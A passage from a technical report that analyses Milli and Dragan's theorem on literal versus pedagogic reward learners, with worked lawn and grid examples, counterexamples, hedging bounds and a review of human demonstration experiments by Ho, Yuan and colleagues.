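|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The matched pair's advantage is fourfold when demonstrations are scarce and shrinks to 0.12 when they are plentiful.

Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, found a similar advantage in a more abstract setting. Before each example, the teacher and learner both recalculate which examples a helpful teacher would choose, given the learner's current beliefs. In most of the randomly generated problems, the learner converged on the truth faster this way than when the teacher drew examples from a fixed distribution and the learner applied Bayes' rule using that distribution.

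The faster, cooperative pair also depends on a closer match between the learner's prior and what the teacher thinks it is. The cooperative learner could fail when the teacher was wrong about its prior, whereas an ordinary Bayesian learner with the right model of the examples eventually finds the truth from any prior that doesn't exclude it. From their simulations, Wang and colleagues conjecture that if the two priors differ by less than ε, the success rate stays above 1 − ε/c, where c is the probability the teacher thinks the learner initially gives to the truth. With c = 1/4 and ε = 0.05, the conjectured lower bound is 80%.

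All these teachers were computer programs, so the results show how much a learner can gain from a teacher who behaves as designed, but not how often people behave that way.

### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan write U(H, R) for the payoff when person H meets learner R, averaged over the reward functions that the person might have. The payoff can be the total reward that the pair earns or the accuracy of the learner's inference. H₀ and H₁ are the literal and pedagogic persons, and R₀ and R₁ are the literal and pedagogic learners, including whatever they do with their beliefs. The ranking is

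U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The result requires each learner to be a *best response* to its own type of person, meaning that no other learner would get a higher payoff with that person. It also requires the pedagogic person to be an *improving response* to the literal learner, meaning that she does at least as well with that learner as the literal person does. This second condition is weaker than a best response, and Milli and Dragan chose it because people rarely find the perfect lesson. The pedagogic person can be irrational to any degree as long as her teaching doesn't lower the payoff below the literal person's.

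Each inequality follows from one of these premises.

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is a best response to the pedagogic person, so the literal learner can't do better with her.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the pedagogic person is an improving response to the literal learner.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is a best response to the literal person, so the pedagogic learner can't do better with her.

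Together, the second and third inequalities give U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), which compares the two mismatched pairs. The argument doesn't depend on the task or, as Milli and Dragan note, on the literal person being at the bottom of the recursion. So a learner that expects one level of teaching is more robust, in the same sense, than one that expects two.

In the lawn example, suppose grass is allowed or forbidden with equal probability, and the robot watches one walk before making its own way to the goal. (The payoffs and calculations for the lawn in this section are this report's own.) Crossing the lawn earns the robot 3 points if grass is allowed and loses it 1 point if it isn't, while the detour earns nothing. After a pavement walk, the literal learner gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3, so its expected gain from crossing is 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 of a point, and it crosses. The pedagogic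 learner gives "forbidden" a probability of 1 and takes the detour. After a walk on the grass, both learners cross.

| Average payoff | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic learner | 0.75 | 1.5 |

In the order of the ranking, the payoffs are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.75, as the theorem requires. The pedagogic learner loses 0.25 with a literal person because it takes the detour half the time when the lawn is open.

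### When teaching makes things worse

The assumption about the demonstrator is the less reliable one. In Milli and Dragan's formula, H₁(d | r) ∝ L₀(r | d), the probability that she chooses a demonstration is proportional to the literal learner's belief in the true reward after seeing it. Psychologists call this *probability matching*, and it can leave the learner worse off than if she had not tried to teach.

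In this report's own example, two reward functions, A and B, are equally probable, and there are three possible demonstrations. The first two columns list the probability that a literal person gives each demonstration under A and under B. The remaining columns are calculated from these using Bayes' rule and the teaching formula.

| Demonstration | Literal person, A | Literal person, B | Literal learner's belief in A | Matching teacher, A | Matching teacher, B |
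|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The literal learner guesses A after demonstration 1 and B after the others. With a literal person, it is right 98% of the time under A and always under B, so U(H₀, R₀) = 0.99. With the matching pedagogic person, it is right only 74% of the time under A, so U(H₁, R₀) = 0.87. The pedagogic learner makes the same guesses, so U(H₀, R₁) = 0.99. The literal learner therefore does worse with a pedagogic person than the pedagogic learner does with a literal person, so the headline inequality is false.

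The problem comes from demonstration 2. A literal person whose reward is A almost never gives it, but the matching teacher ignores this. She chooses demonstrations in proportion to the belief in A that each would produce, which is 1 for demonstration 1 and 1/3 for demonstration 2, so she gives demonstration 2 a quarter of the time. The literal person already communicates her reward very well by accident, and the teacher's choices are noisier.

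A sharper teacher restores the ranking. If she raises the learner's belief to the fourth power before rescaling, accuracy rises to 0.994, and any exponent above about 3.5 is enough to restore the ranking. Milli and Dragan mention that researchers usually use an exponential version, H₁(d | r) ∝ exp(L₀(r | d)), which they also use in their experiments. Taken literally, this version is even flatter, because the exponential of a number between 0 and 1 varies by a factor of at most 2.7, and accuracy in the example falls to 0.68. Multiplying the belief by 10 before taking the exponential raises accuracy to 0.999. In the experiments, the weight κ on teaching and the temperature τ set how sharp the teacher is.

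Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) had already found the same weakness in a model of language, described in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, where a speaker and a listener take turns reasoning about each other. Other researchers had conjectured that each round of reasoning improves communication. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that the listener's step can never reduce the expected payoff, but the speaker's step can. The softmax speaker effectively maximises the payoff plus a bonus for randomness, so she may accept worse communication to get more of the bonus. Their listener corresponds to the learner here, and their speaker to the pedagogic person.

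They also find that the payoff can't fall when the speaker starts out as random as the literal meanings of her words allow. They suspect that most simulations start near this point, which would explain why nobody had noticed the problem. The open lawn is similar because a literal walker there picks her route at random. Even a gentle teacher, with an exponent of 1, raises the literal learner's accuracy there from 0.75 to 0.875.

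The same holds in a teaching problem from *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017). A learner has to find which of three thresholds separates minus from plus on a short number line, and a teacher shows it two labelled points. Yang and colleagues measure success by the probability that the learner gives to the right answer. A teacher who always picks the most helpful pair scores 1. By this report's arithmetic, a demonstrator who picks at random among the pairs that fit the truth scores 0.60 and a matching teacher scores 0.73, which is better than random choice but far below the best teacher.

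Milli and Dragan's theorem is correct, but a person can satisfy their formula for teaching without satisfying the theorem's premise. A designer who wants to rely on the ranking has to check that teaching helps the literal learner in their task. If it doesn't, the two outer inequalities still hold, so each learner is still the best choice for its own type of person.

The premise about the learner can also fail, because whether a learner is a best response depends on how it turns its beliefs into an answer. When the payoff is the chance of guessing correctly, the best response is to guess the most probable reward function, as Milli and Dragan's learners do. When the payoff is the reward earned in a task, the best response is to choose the actions with the highest average reward under the learner's beliefs. Under Yang and colleagues' measure, reporting an honest posterior isn't a best response,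 because a learner scores higher by claiming certainty in the answer it considers most probable. In the lawn example with a literal person, the literal learner scores 0.67 by reporting its honest posterior, and the pedagogic learner scores 0.75 with unjustified certainty.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' results depart from the ranking for a related reason. With 100 demonstrations per goal, their pragmatic learner scored 0.52 with a naive teacher, while the literal learner scored 0.15 with the same teacher and 0.31 with a pedagogical one. Neither learner had a model of the teacher. Each inferred goals from what its own half-trained policy would have done, so the literal learner was not a best response to the naive teacher. The pragmatic learner got an extra reward for acting in ways from which it could infer its own goals, and this helped it interpret any teacher. They stress that this is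 different from detecting whether a teacher is pedagogical. Their experiment is good evidence for training a learner this way, but it provides little evidence of how much a learner loses by assuming the wrong type.

### The worst case and the average case

Even when both premises hold, the inequality between the mismatched pairs compares two learners paired with different kinds of people. A robot's designer has to choose a learner before knowing which kind of person it will face, and so needs to compare the two learners with the same people.

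The literal learner ranks higher with literal people, and the pedagogic learner ranks higher with pedagogic people. The theorem adds that, when this ranking holds, no learner has a better worst case than the literal learner. The literal learner's payoff is lowest with a literal person, where it gets U(H₀, R₀). No other learner can get more than that with her, because the literal learner is the best response to her. This is a strong reason to use the literal learner when a designer knows nothing about the users, or when a single bad outcome would be very harmful.

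The average case depends on how many people teach. Let q be the share who do. The pedagogic learner gains G = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀) over the literal learner with each pedagogic person and loses C = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁) with each literal one. It does better on average when qG > (1 − q)C, or

q > C / (C + G)

The ranking guarantees that C and G are not negative but does not limit their sizes, so the threshold can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the lawn example, C is 0.25 and G is 0.5, so the pedagogic learner does better when more than a third of people are teaching. If crossing an open lawn saves 10 points instead of 3, the threshold is 80%, and if it saves 100 points, it is 98%. The threshold rises because the pedagogic learner's mistake is refusing to cross an open lawn, which loses more points when the detour is longer.

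The ranking is also based on an average over reward functions. If the grass is forbidden, the pedagogic learner does better than the literal one even with a literal person, because it takes the detour while the literal learner walks on the grass and loses a point. Over many lawns, the literal learner's gains on the open ones outweigh these losses if about half the lawns are open, as its prior assumes.

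Designers have some influence over whether people teach their robot, since they write the instructions. The middle inequality implies that a literal learner does at least as well when people teach it as when they simply act. Milli and Dragan suggest that helping people teach may be a better direction than building robots that assume people already do, and that simpler robots might be easier to teach.

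### Hedging between the types

A learner that infers the demonstrator's type doesn't have to commit to either assumption. Suppose it starts with a prior probability p that the demonstrator is teaching, then acts optimally on its beliefs. If a share p of demonstrators really do teach, no other learner has a higher average payoff, whatever the task.

This is enough to place it in relation to the other two learners. Call it Rₚ. Its average over the two types is at least as high as the literal learner's:

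(1 − p) U(H₀, Rₚ) + p U(H₁, Rₚ) ≥ (1 − p) U(H₀, R₀) + p U(H₁, R₀)

With literal people, Rₚ can't beat the literal learner, so the inequality can hold only if Rₚ does at least as well as the literal learner with pedagogic people. The same argument, with the pedagogic learner in place of the literal one, shows that Rₚ does at least as well as the pedagogic learner with literal people. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, then, the type-inferring learner falls between the other two with both kinds of people. (This argument and the bound below are this report's own derivations.)

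The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the true reward function. A perfect score is 0, and a learner that gave the true function a probability of zero scores minus infinity. Unlike with Yang and colleagues' measure, a learner gets its best expected score by reporting its posterior unchanged. After one walk past the lawn, the average scores are as follows.

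| Learner | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | −0.477 | −0.203 |
| Type-inferring, p = 0.1 | −0.478 | −0.186 |
| Type-inferring, p = 0.5 | −0.514 | −0.112 |
| Type-inferring, p = 0.9 | −0.786 | −0.024 |
| Pedagogic | −∞ | 0 |

The literal learner still has the best worst case, since −0.477 is the highest number in the left column. But moving from p = 0 to p = 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.001 with literal people and raises it by 0.017 with pedagogic ones. The even prior beats the literal learner on average when more than 29% of people teach. The pedagogic learner can't do best on average unless everyone teaches, because its loss becomes infinite if a literal person even once chooses the pavement over an open lawn.

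Another way to compare the learners is by *regret*, which is how far each one falls short of a learner that knows the person's type. The literal learner's largest regret is 0.203, which occurs when the person is pedagogic, while the learner with an even prior has a largest regret of 0.112. A prior of about 0.65 lowers this to 0.08. A designer who cares about the lowest possible score should therefore choose the literal learner, while one who wants to limit the largest loss from not knowing the type should hedge between the types.

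The cost of hedging has a general limit. Let P(z) be the prior probability of the person's true type, let H_z(d | r) be the probability that this type gives demonstration d when the reward is r, and let m(d | r) be the mixture that the type-inferring learner uses, Σ P(z′) H_z′(d | r). Write H_z(d) and m(d) for the same quantities averaged over the prior on rewards. By Bayes' rule, a learner that knows the type beats the type-inferring learner on demonstration d by

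ln P(r | d, z) − ln P(r | d) = ln [H_z(d | r) / m(d | r)] − ln [H_z(d) / m(d)]

The mixture includes the true type with weight P(z), so m(d | r) is at least P(z) H_z(d | r), and the first logarithm on the right is at most −ln P(z). The second logarithm, averaged over the demonstrations that this type of person gives, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so subtracting it cannot raise the total. Averaged over the reward prior and the person's demonstrations, the loss from hedging is therefore at most −ln P(z).

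With an even prior, the average extra loss is at most ln 2, or 0.693. On the lawn it is much lower, at 0.037 with literal people and 0.112 with pedagogic ones. A learner that gives the true type a prior of 0.1 could lose up to 2.3 on average. The extra loss on a single walk can be higher or lower than the average. When a literal person takes the pavement past an open lawn, for example, the even-prior learner gives "allowed" a probability of 0.2 instead of 1/3 and loses an extra 0.51.

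In the derivation, d stands for all the evidence from one person. If her type is fixed, the total loss from not knowing it stays below −ln P(z), however many demonstrations she gives. If her type changes with each demonstration, the limit applies to each one separately, so the total can grow.

The limit holds only if one of the types in the model is the true one. If a walker keeps to the pavement out of habit, whatever the rule about the grass, her route carries no information about the rule, so the learner should stay at 1/2, which scores −0.693. After one walk, the literal learner averages −0.752, the type-inferring learner with an even prior averages −0.916, and the pedagogic learner gets minus infinity. After ten walks, the literal learner averages −3.5 and the type-inferring learner −3.8, because both have become almost certain that the grass is forbidden. Including a teacher among the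 types makes the learner do slightly worse with this walker. Adding a type for people with fixed habits would solve the problem, but only if the designer thought of it beforehand.

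## How literal and pedagogic learners did on people's demonstrations

Real people may violate either of the premises behind the ranking of the four pairs. Milli and Dragan therefore tested both learners on walks that Ho and colleagues had recorded from people for *Showing versus Doing*.

### What people did when they had to teach

Ho and colleagues ran two experiments with sixty people each. Both compared a "Do" group, who earned money by performing a task, with a "Show" group, whose bonus also depended on how well someone else learned from watching them.

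In the first experiment, participants moved across a grid that had three possible goals. Walking into a goal already shows which one it is, but the Show group more often approached from the side that ruled out the other goals (1.82 times per goal on average, against 1.05 for the Do group). They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, where the teaching model predicted no difference between the groups, so people were teaching in a way the model did not capture. Ho and colleagues suggest that swerving may have been a way to signal a direct move towards the goal.

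Milli and Dragan's data come from the second experiment. Participants crossed a grid of white, orange, purple and cyan tiles to reach a goal. They earned 10 points for each completed round, and each point was worth two cents. White tiles were always safe. Each of the other three colours was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions.

All participants started as learners. In each of eight rounds, they walked a grid, saw which tiles lost them points, and then used what they had learned on a new grid without feedback. In the next phase, both groups knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own walks, but the Show group also expected to be paid for the points their learner would win on a different grid. After dropping two participants with missing data, Ho and colleagues had 58 left.

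The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Average | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Revisits to the same state | 0.10 | 1.38 |

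Entropy is zero when all the visits are to one colour and rises as they spread over more colours. All three differences were significant at the 1% level. The figures for revisits contain a mistake, because the published means and standard errors imply a test statistic of about 5.8 but the paper prints 2.82. The difference would be significant with either value.

The two groups won about the same number of points. Players lose no points for stepping on safe tiles or taking extra steps, so a detour over safe colours only takes more time. Someone teaching a beginner to cook also has to keep the food from burning, and might teach less as a result.

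Ho and colleagues then gave the walks to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the tile values that would make the observed walk most probable if the walker were literal rather than teaching. Overall, it came closer to the true values when it learned from the Show group. This supports the middle inequality of the ranking, U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), with real people as the teachers. The table suggests this is because a person who just wants to reach the goal has no need to step on orange if a white tile will do, so the algorithm gets little evidence about orange.

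An ordinary planning model (the literal demonstrator) fitted the Do group's walks better, and the teaching model fitted the Show group's better. Adding more noise to the planning model did not make up the difference, so the Show group's detours were not just carelessness. However, the fits maximised the likelihood of the median walk, so a model could fit well by that measure and still describe many of the walks badly.

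The teaching-strength exponent that best fitted the Show group was 1 for five of the eight reward functions, and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. An exponent of 1 is probability matching, which made the literal learner worse off in the example with three demonstrations. On the coloured tiles, the Show group's walks still helped a literal learner, even though an exponent of 1 often fitted them best.

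### A teacher who plans one step at a time

In the 2016 teaching model, the teacher chooses a whole walk from a finite list. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) introduced a teacher who chooses each step while tracking what an observer believes. Milli and Dragan used this version in their tests, with the parameter values that had best matched people's walks qualitatively.

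Let b_t(r) be the literal learner's belief in reward function r after t steps, and c_t(r) the pedagogic learner's. Both start at 1/8 for every r. There are four models.

1. The literal person follows the softmax rule: H_L(a | s, r) ∝ exp(Q_r(s, a) / τ_L).
2. The literal learner updates its belief after every step: b_{t+1}(r) ∝ H_L(a_t | s_t, r) b_t(r).
3. The pedagogic person does the same with her teaching bonus included: H_P(a | s, r) ∝ exp(Q_{r′}(s, a) / τ_P), where r′ is r plus κ [b_{t+1}(r) − b_t(r)] at each step.
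4. The pedagogic learner updates with her formula: c_{t+1}(r) ∝ H_P(a_t | s_t, r) c_t(r).

(The published updates also include the probability that a move leads to the next square. It is the same under every reward function, so it cancels. The 2019 paper describes the pedagogic learner as assuming a literal person, but its formula uses the pedagogic one, and Milli corrected the wording in her thesis.)

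When we add up the bonuses over a walk, the intermediate beliefs cancel, leaving κ times the change in the learner's belief in the truth, which starts at 1/8. The teacher can therefore earn at most 7κ/8 from teaching, however long she walks. If she discounts the future, she also prefers to raise the belief early.

The bonus can make loops worthwhile. Suppose the literal learner is unsure only about orange, and the walker can reach her next square equally well over an orange tile or a white one. At a temperature of one, a literal walker picks orange half the time if it is safe and 12% of the time if it loses her 2 points. The walker's first step on orange raises the learner's belief that it is safe from 0.50 to 0.81. If she can return to the same choice by a step that gives the learner no information, a second visit raises the belief to 0.95 and a third to 0.99. Her bonuses for the three visits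 are 0.31κ, 0.14κ and 0.04κ, so she has a reason to loop once or twice but little reason to continue.

This teacher needs abilities that people may lack. She has to know exactly what the literal learner believes after every step, and Ho and colleagues concede that a real demonstrator rarely does. She also has to plan for both the learner's future beliefs and her own position. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) later gave a fuller account of the theory in *Communication in Action*. They solved this planning problem on a computer by considering only a limited set of beliefs that the observer was likely to reach. They present the model as a description of the problem people face when they demonstrate something, and don't claim that people's minds compute the answer in the same way.

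That may be enough for a psychologist, but a pedagogic learner inverts the model's formula with Bayes' rule, so its inferences depend on how probable each step is under each of the eight reward functions.

### The order of the four pairs

Milli and Dragan scored each learner by its accuracy, the share of demonstrations after which its most probable reward function was the true one. Random guessing would be right one time in eight.

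With people's demonstrations, the four pairs finished in this order, from the most accurate to the least.

| Place | Learner | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Literal | Teach |
| 2 | Pedagogic | Teach |
| 3 | Literal | Do the task |
| 4 | Pedagogic | Do the task |

According to the theorem, the pedagogic learner should do better than the literal one when people teach. Here it did slightly worse, although the difference was not significant. The results for the two mismatched pairs agreed with the theorem. A literal learner with people who were teaching did significantly better than a pedagogic learner with people who were just doing the task.

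Milli and Dragan conclude that the robot should be literal whether the person is teaching or just doing the task. The ranking of the results supports this, but the significant result is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares the two mismatched pairs, which, as in the theorem, differ in their people as well as their learners, and the Show group, who were told to teach, gave more informative demonstrations. The two learners did not reliably differ when both saw the Show group's demonstrations. The literal learner did better with people told to do the task, but Milli and Dragan do not say whether that difference alone was significant.

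The data show no sign that assuming teaching helped, even with people who were trying to teach. Whether the assumption hurt is less clear. The pedagogic learner's gain with each teacher, G, was zero or slightly negative. If that is the true value, no share of teachers is large enough to justify using a pedagogic learner. But the difference was not significant, so the true gain could also be small and positive.

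The pedagogic learner's failure is surprising because it had some advantages that a household robot would lack. Its model's parameters had been chosen so that the model's walks resembled those of these same people. The true reward function was always among its eight candidates. The participants had just spent eight rounds as learners, so they knew what another learner would need to find out.

Milli and Dragan also tested the learners on demonstrations generated from their own literal and pedagogic models. With the simulated teachers, the pedagogic learner's model was correct, and it beat the literal learner, as the theorem requires. Its accuracy was about 100%, and the literal learner's was below 90%. Unlike the simulated teachers, people told to teach did not behave as the pedagogic model predicted.

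Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it ignores confidence, which was the only difference between the two lawn learners after one pavement walk. A robot that acts on its beliefs could lose points by being too confident or gain them by being rightly confident, but these results would show either effect only if the most probable reward function changed.

The sample is also small, with about thirty people in each group, and they all walked one kind of grid with three features that were either safe or not. Learning what someone wants in a kitchen involves many more features, and most of them aren't yes or no. The Show group could also make their demonstrations as long as they liked, because they had many tiles they could step on without penalty, and some participants took more than 25 steps.

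### Human observers who expect to be taught

People seem to benefit from assuming that the demonstrator is teaching, although that assumption did not help the machine. In the 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues showed human observers demonstrations from someone who was either doing a task or showing how to do it. They told the observers either that the demonstrator meant to communicate or that she did not, so the intention and the interpretation could match or differ, much as in the four pairs. Observers learned more when the demonstrator had meant to show the task, and also when they took her behaviour as showing.

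Ho and colleagues consider this support for their model, whose predictions corresponded to the observers' judgements. It is at least evidence that demonstrations contain something a learner can use if it knows they are lessons. But human observers may know more about how people teach than the formula captures, and might, for example, understand a swerve that the 2016 model did not predict. They may also watch more carefully when they believe someone is trying to show them something, which a machine running Bayes' rule does not do.

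An observer can also be unsure whether a person is communicating at all. Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe someone who, like the type-inferring learner of the joint model, has to work out both where another person thinks the cookies are and whether she is trying to show him. They mention this case as a possible extension and concentrate on observers who assume either that the person is communicating or that she isn't.

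### Teachers who choose from ten arrows

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) did find that a learner with human teachers does better if it models the teacher. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, they asked 20 university students to teach a machine the rewards on 5-by-5 maps with good, bad and neutral squares. At each step, the program drew ten arrows on randomly chosen squares, each showing the learner which way to go from that square, and the student picked the most helpful one. The students could see the learner's current estimate of every reward and the moves it would make as a result.

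The *naive* learner in the study takes the chosen arrow at face value. It adjusts its estimated rewards a little so that the move becomes more probable under the softmax rule. In symbols, if θ stands for the estimated rewards, η for the learning rate and g(x) for the gradient of the loss on arrow x, its update is

θ_new = θ − η g(x)

The *teacher-aware* learner also asks why the student picked that arrow over the other nine. It assumes that a student chooses arrow x with a probability proportional to exp(β V(x)), where V(x) estimates how much closer x would bring the learner to the true rewards and β sets how reliably she picks the best. This leads to an additional term:

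θ_new = θ − η g(x) − 2βη² [g(x) − ḡ]

Here ḡ is the average gradient over the ten arrows, weighted by the probability the learner gave each choice. The new term moves the estimate further in the direction that separates the chosen arrow from the rejected ones. Similarly, in an example from Ho, Cushman and colleagues, a friend who says he ate some of the pizza implies that some is left, because he would have said "all" if he had finished it.

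Every student taught both learners on the same maps, in random order. The teacher-aware learner got closer to the true rewards than the literal learner, behaved more like someone who knew them, and collected more reward (all differences significant at the 1% level). The teacher-aware learner learned less from the students than from a computer teacher that chose arrows by the rule the learner expected, as we would expect if people only partly follow that rule.

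When Yuan and colleagues replaced the students with a program that picked arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more. It was treating accidental choices as meaningful, as the pedagogic learner did on the open lawn. They also tried a simulated teacher that always picked the least helpful example. A learner with the sign of β reversed to account for this still learned well, while the naive learner barely improved. The benefit therefore came from a roughly correct model of how the examples were selected, and did not require a helpful teacher.

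The result from the 20 students appears to contradict the one from the coloured tiles, but the two situations are very different.

| | Coloured tiles | Ten arrows |
|---|---|---|
| The person's job | Reach the goal and, in the Show group, teach | Only teach |
| Possible demonstrations | Any walk, of any length | Ten, all visible to the learner |
| What the person sees of the learner | Nothing | Its current rewards and likely moves |
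| Learner's model of the teacher | Plans a whole walk ahead | Picks the best next example |
| Measure | Most probable of eight reward functions | Distance from true rewards, behaviour and reward earned |

The most important difference is probably whether the learner knows the demonstrator's options. To learn from what a teacher didn't do, a learner needs to know what she could have done. In the arrow task it knows this exactly. On the coloured tiles, it has to assume that the walker considered routes and loops that may never have occurred to her, and it draws conclusions from her not taking them. Yuan and colleagues similarly say that their method suits robots whose users choose from a fixed set of instructions. Peltola and colleagues' search system, which also did better with human users when it allowed for their planning, let them answer only yes or no.

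The arrow task also requires less of the person. The learner's beliefs are on the screen, so she doesn't have to imagine them, and she only has to choose one good example at a time. She is also clearly told to teach, while the Show group had to balance teaching against earning points on their own walks.

Some of the teacher-aware learner's advantage may come from taking bigger steps. In the simulated version of this reward-learning task, Yuan and colleagues used η = 0.001 and β = 25,000, which makes the multiplier on the extra term 0.05, or fifty times the learning rate. Larger steps speed up learning when they go in a good direction, and the students mostly chose good directions. The random-teacher test shows that larger steps don't help when the examples are poor, but not how a naive learner with a higher learning rate would have done when learning from the students.

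Every student in the study was teaching rather than simply doing a task, so the experiment compares the two learners in the one situation where the theorem also favours the learner that expects teaching. It cannot show how much worse that learner would do with people who move around the map for their own purposes. The program that picked arrows at random is a poor substitute for such people, because even someone who isn't teaching usually heads for the good squares.

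## Estimating how pedagogic people are, and why it did not improve the learner

Milli and Dragan's pedagogic learner got nearly every reward function right when its own model of a teacher generated the demonstrations. It did slightly worse than the literal learner when the demonstrations came from people who were trying to teach. People must therefore depart from the pedagogic model in a way that hurts the pedagogic learner more than the literal one. Milli and Dragan hypothesize that people who are trying to teach are still literal some of the time.

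The hypothesis comes from Milli and Dragan's ranking of the four pairings of person and learner. The pedagogic learner does best of all with pedagogic people and worst of all with literal ones, and the literal learner's two results fall in between. So if a group of people shifts from pedagogic towards literal, the pedagogic learner's performance drops more than the literal learner's. Milli and Dragan tested the hypothesis by mixing their two models of the person, first demonstration by demonstration and then action by action.

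### Sorting people by the model that fits them

For each participant in the coloured-tile experiment, Milli and Dragan checked which model made that person's walks more probable. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. The pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of the people Ho and colleagues had asked to teach.

They then simulated a group in which the pedagogic model produced 70% of the demonstrations and the literal model produced the rest. The pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal learner's hardly changed. Each simulated demonstration comes from one model or the other, so the 90% is a weighted average of the pedagogic learner's accuracy on the two kinds. If it is right about 100% of the time on pedagogic demonstrations, it must be right about 67% of the time on literal ones, since 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 67 is about 90.

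The 70% is a rough estimate. It corresponds to about 21 of the roughly thirty people in the group, and with a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%. Over that range, the pedagogic learner's accuracy would run from about 84% to 94%.

A better fit is also an imperfect sign that someone was teaching. The pedagogic model fitted better for about 10% of the people who had no reason to teach, and it may have fitted worse for some people who did teach. If the comparison misses three in ten real teachers, it would classify only 70% of people as teachers even in a group where everybody taught. Some of the remaining 30% may have been teaching in ways that the pedagogic model doesn't describe, such as the swerves in Ho and colleagues' first experiment.

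### Mixing the models action by action

In the second test, a person can act pedagogically at one step and literally at the next. The probability of an action is

H_M(a | s, r) = α H_P(a | s, r) + (1 − α) H_L(a | s, r)

where H_P and H_L are the pedagogic and literal models and α is the mixture weight. Milli and Dragan looked for the α that made the teaching group's walks most probable. When everyone had to share one value, the best was 0.5. When each person could have their own, the values were "somewhat bimodal", with people tending towards either a low weight or a high one.

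The pedagogic learner's accuracy was 97% when the simulated people all had the estimated weight of 0.5, and 90% when they had the individually estimated weights. The literal learner's accuracy again stayed about the same.

In the lawn example, variation between people can mislead the learner more often than variation within each person. Suppose a walker passes three open lawns, and the pedagogic learner accepts one crossing as proof that grass is allowed. It then makes a mistake only if she takes the pavement all three times. A walker with a weight of 0.5 takes the pavement at each lawn with probability 1/4, so she misleads the learner once in 64 walks. Suppose instead that half the walkers always teach and half are literal, so the average weight is still 0.5. The teachers never mislead the learner, but the literal walkers do so once in eight walks, which makes one in 16 overall. The rate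 is higher because a person who never teaches is more likely to take the pavement every time than a person who teaches at some steps.

Milli and Dragan also attribute the drop from 97% to 90% to individual variation. But they don't report the average of the individual weights, and an average below 0.5 would also have lowered the accuracy.

The two groups of weights are weaker evidence of two kinds of people than they look, because estimates from short walks tend to be extreme. Suppose every walker has a weight of exactly 0.5, and we estimate each weight from three open lawns. The 42% who cross all three get an estimate of 1, another 42% cross two and get 1/3, and the remaining 16% get 0. The estimates fall into separate groups even though the walkers are identical, and none of them equals the true weight. Milli and Dragan had longer walks, so the effect is probably smaller in their data.

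### Why a weight of 0.01 fits far better than zero

Milli and Dragan were surprised that a weight of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted people far better than either pure model. A learner with a weight of 0.01 treats people as literal 99% of the time, so it seems almost the same as the literal model.

This is because the probability of a walk is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a single step with a probability near zero can ruin a model's fit. For example, someone might turn back from the goal to loop over a safe tile. If future rewards lose 5% of their value with each step, delaying the 10-point goal by two steps loses her about 1 point. At a temperature of 0.1, the literal model gives the step back a probability of about 1 in 17,000. If the pedagogic model gives it 1/2, a mixture with α = 0.01 gives it about 1 in 200, which is more than eighty times the literal model's probability. The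 mixture lowers the probability of any ordinary step by at most 1%.

The table shows negative log-likelihoods, the measure that Milli and Dragan plot, where lower is better, for two invented people who each take 15 steps. The first person loops three times, and the literal model gives each of those steps a probability of 1 in 17,000. The second walks past safe colours that a keen teacher would have shown, and the pedagogic model gives three of her steps a probability of 1 in 17,000. All other steps have probability 1/2 under both models.

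| Weight α | Person who loops | Person who walks straight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal) | 37.6 | 10.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.01 | 24.2 | 10.4 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.99 | 10.4 | 24.2 | 17.3 |
| 1 (pedagogic) | 10.4 | 37.6 | 24.0 |

The average has the same shape as Milli and Dragan's result. The best shared weight is 0.5, and moving the weight from 0 to 0.01 produces more than half of the improvement. Yet one of these people always follows the pedagogic model and the other always follows the literal model. A good fit for the mixture therefore doesn't show that people switch between teaching and acting from step to step.

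The improvement from adding a pedagogic model doesn't show that anyone is teaching. If we leave that model out and instead let the literal person move in a random direction on 1% of her steps, on a grid with four directions, the looping person's score falls from 37.6 to 26.3. That is close to the 24.2 that came from adding 1% of teaching. Almost any second model will lower the score if it allows the steps that the first one nearly rules out.

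Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, point out the same property in their measure of a model's error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour to the model. This divergence is small only if the model covers the actions that the person takes. A pure model can describe most steps well and still score very badly because of a few others.

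### The attempted repair

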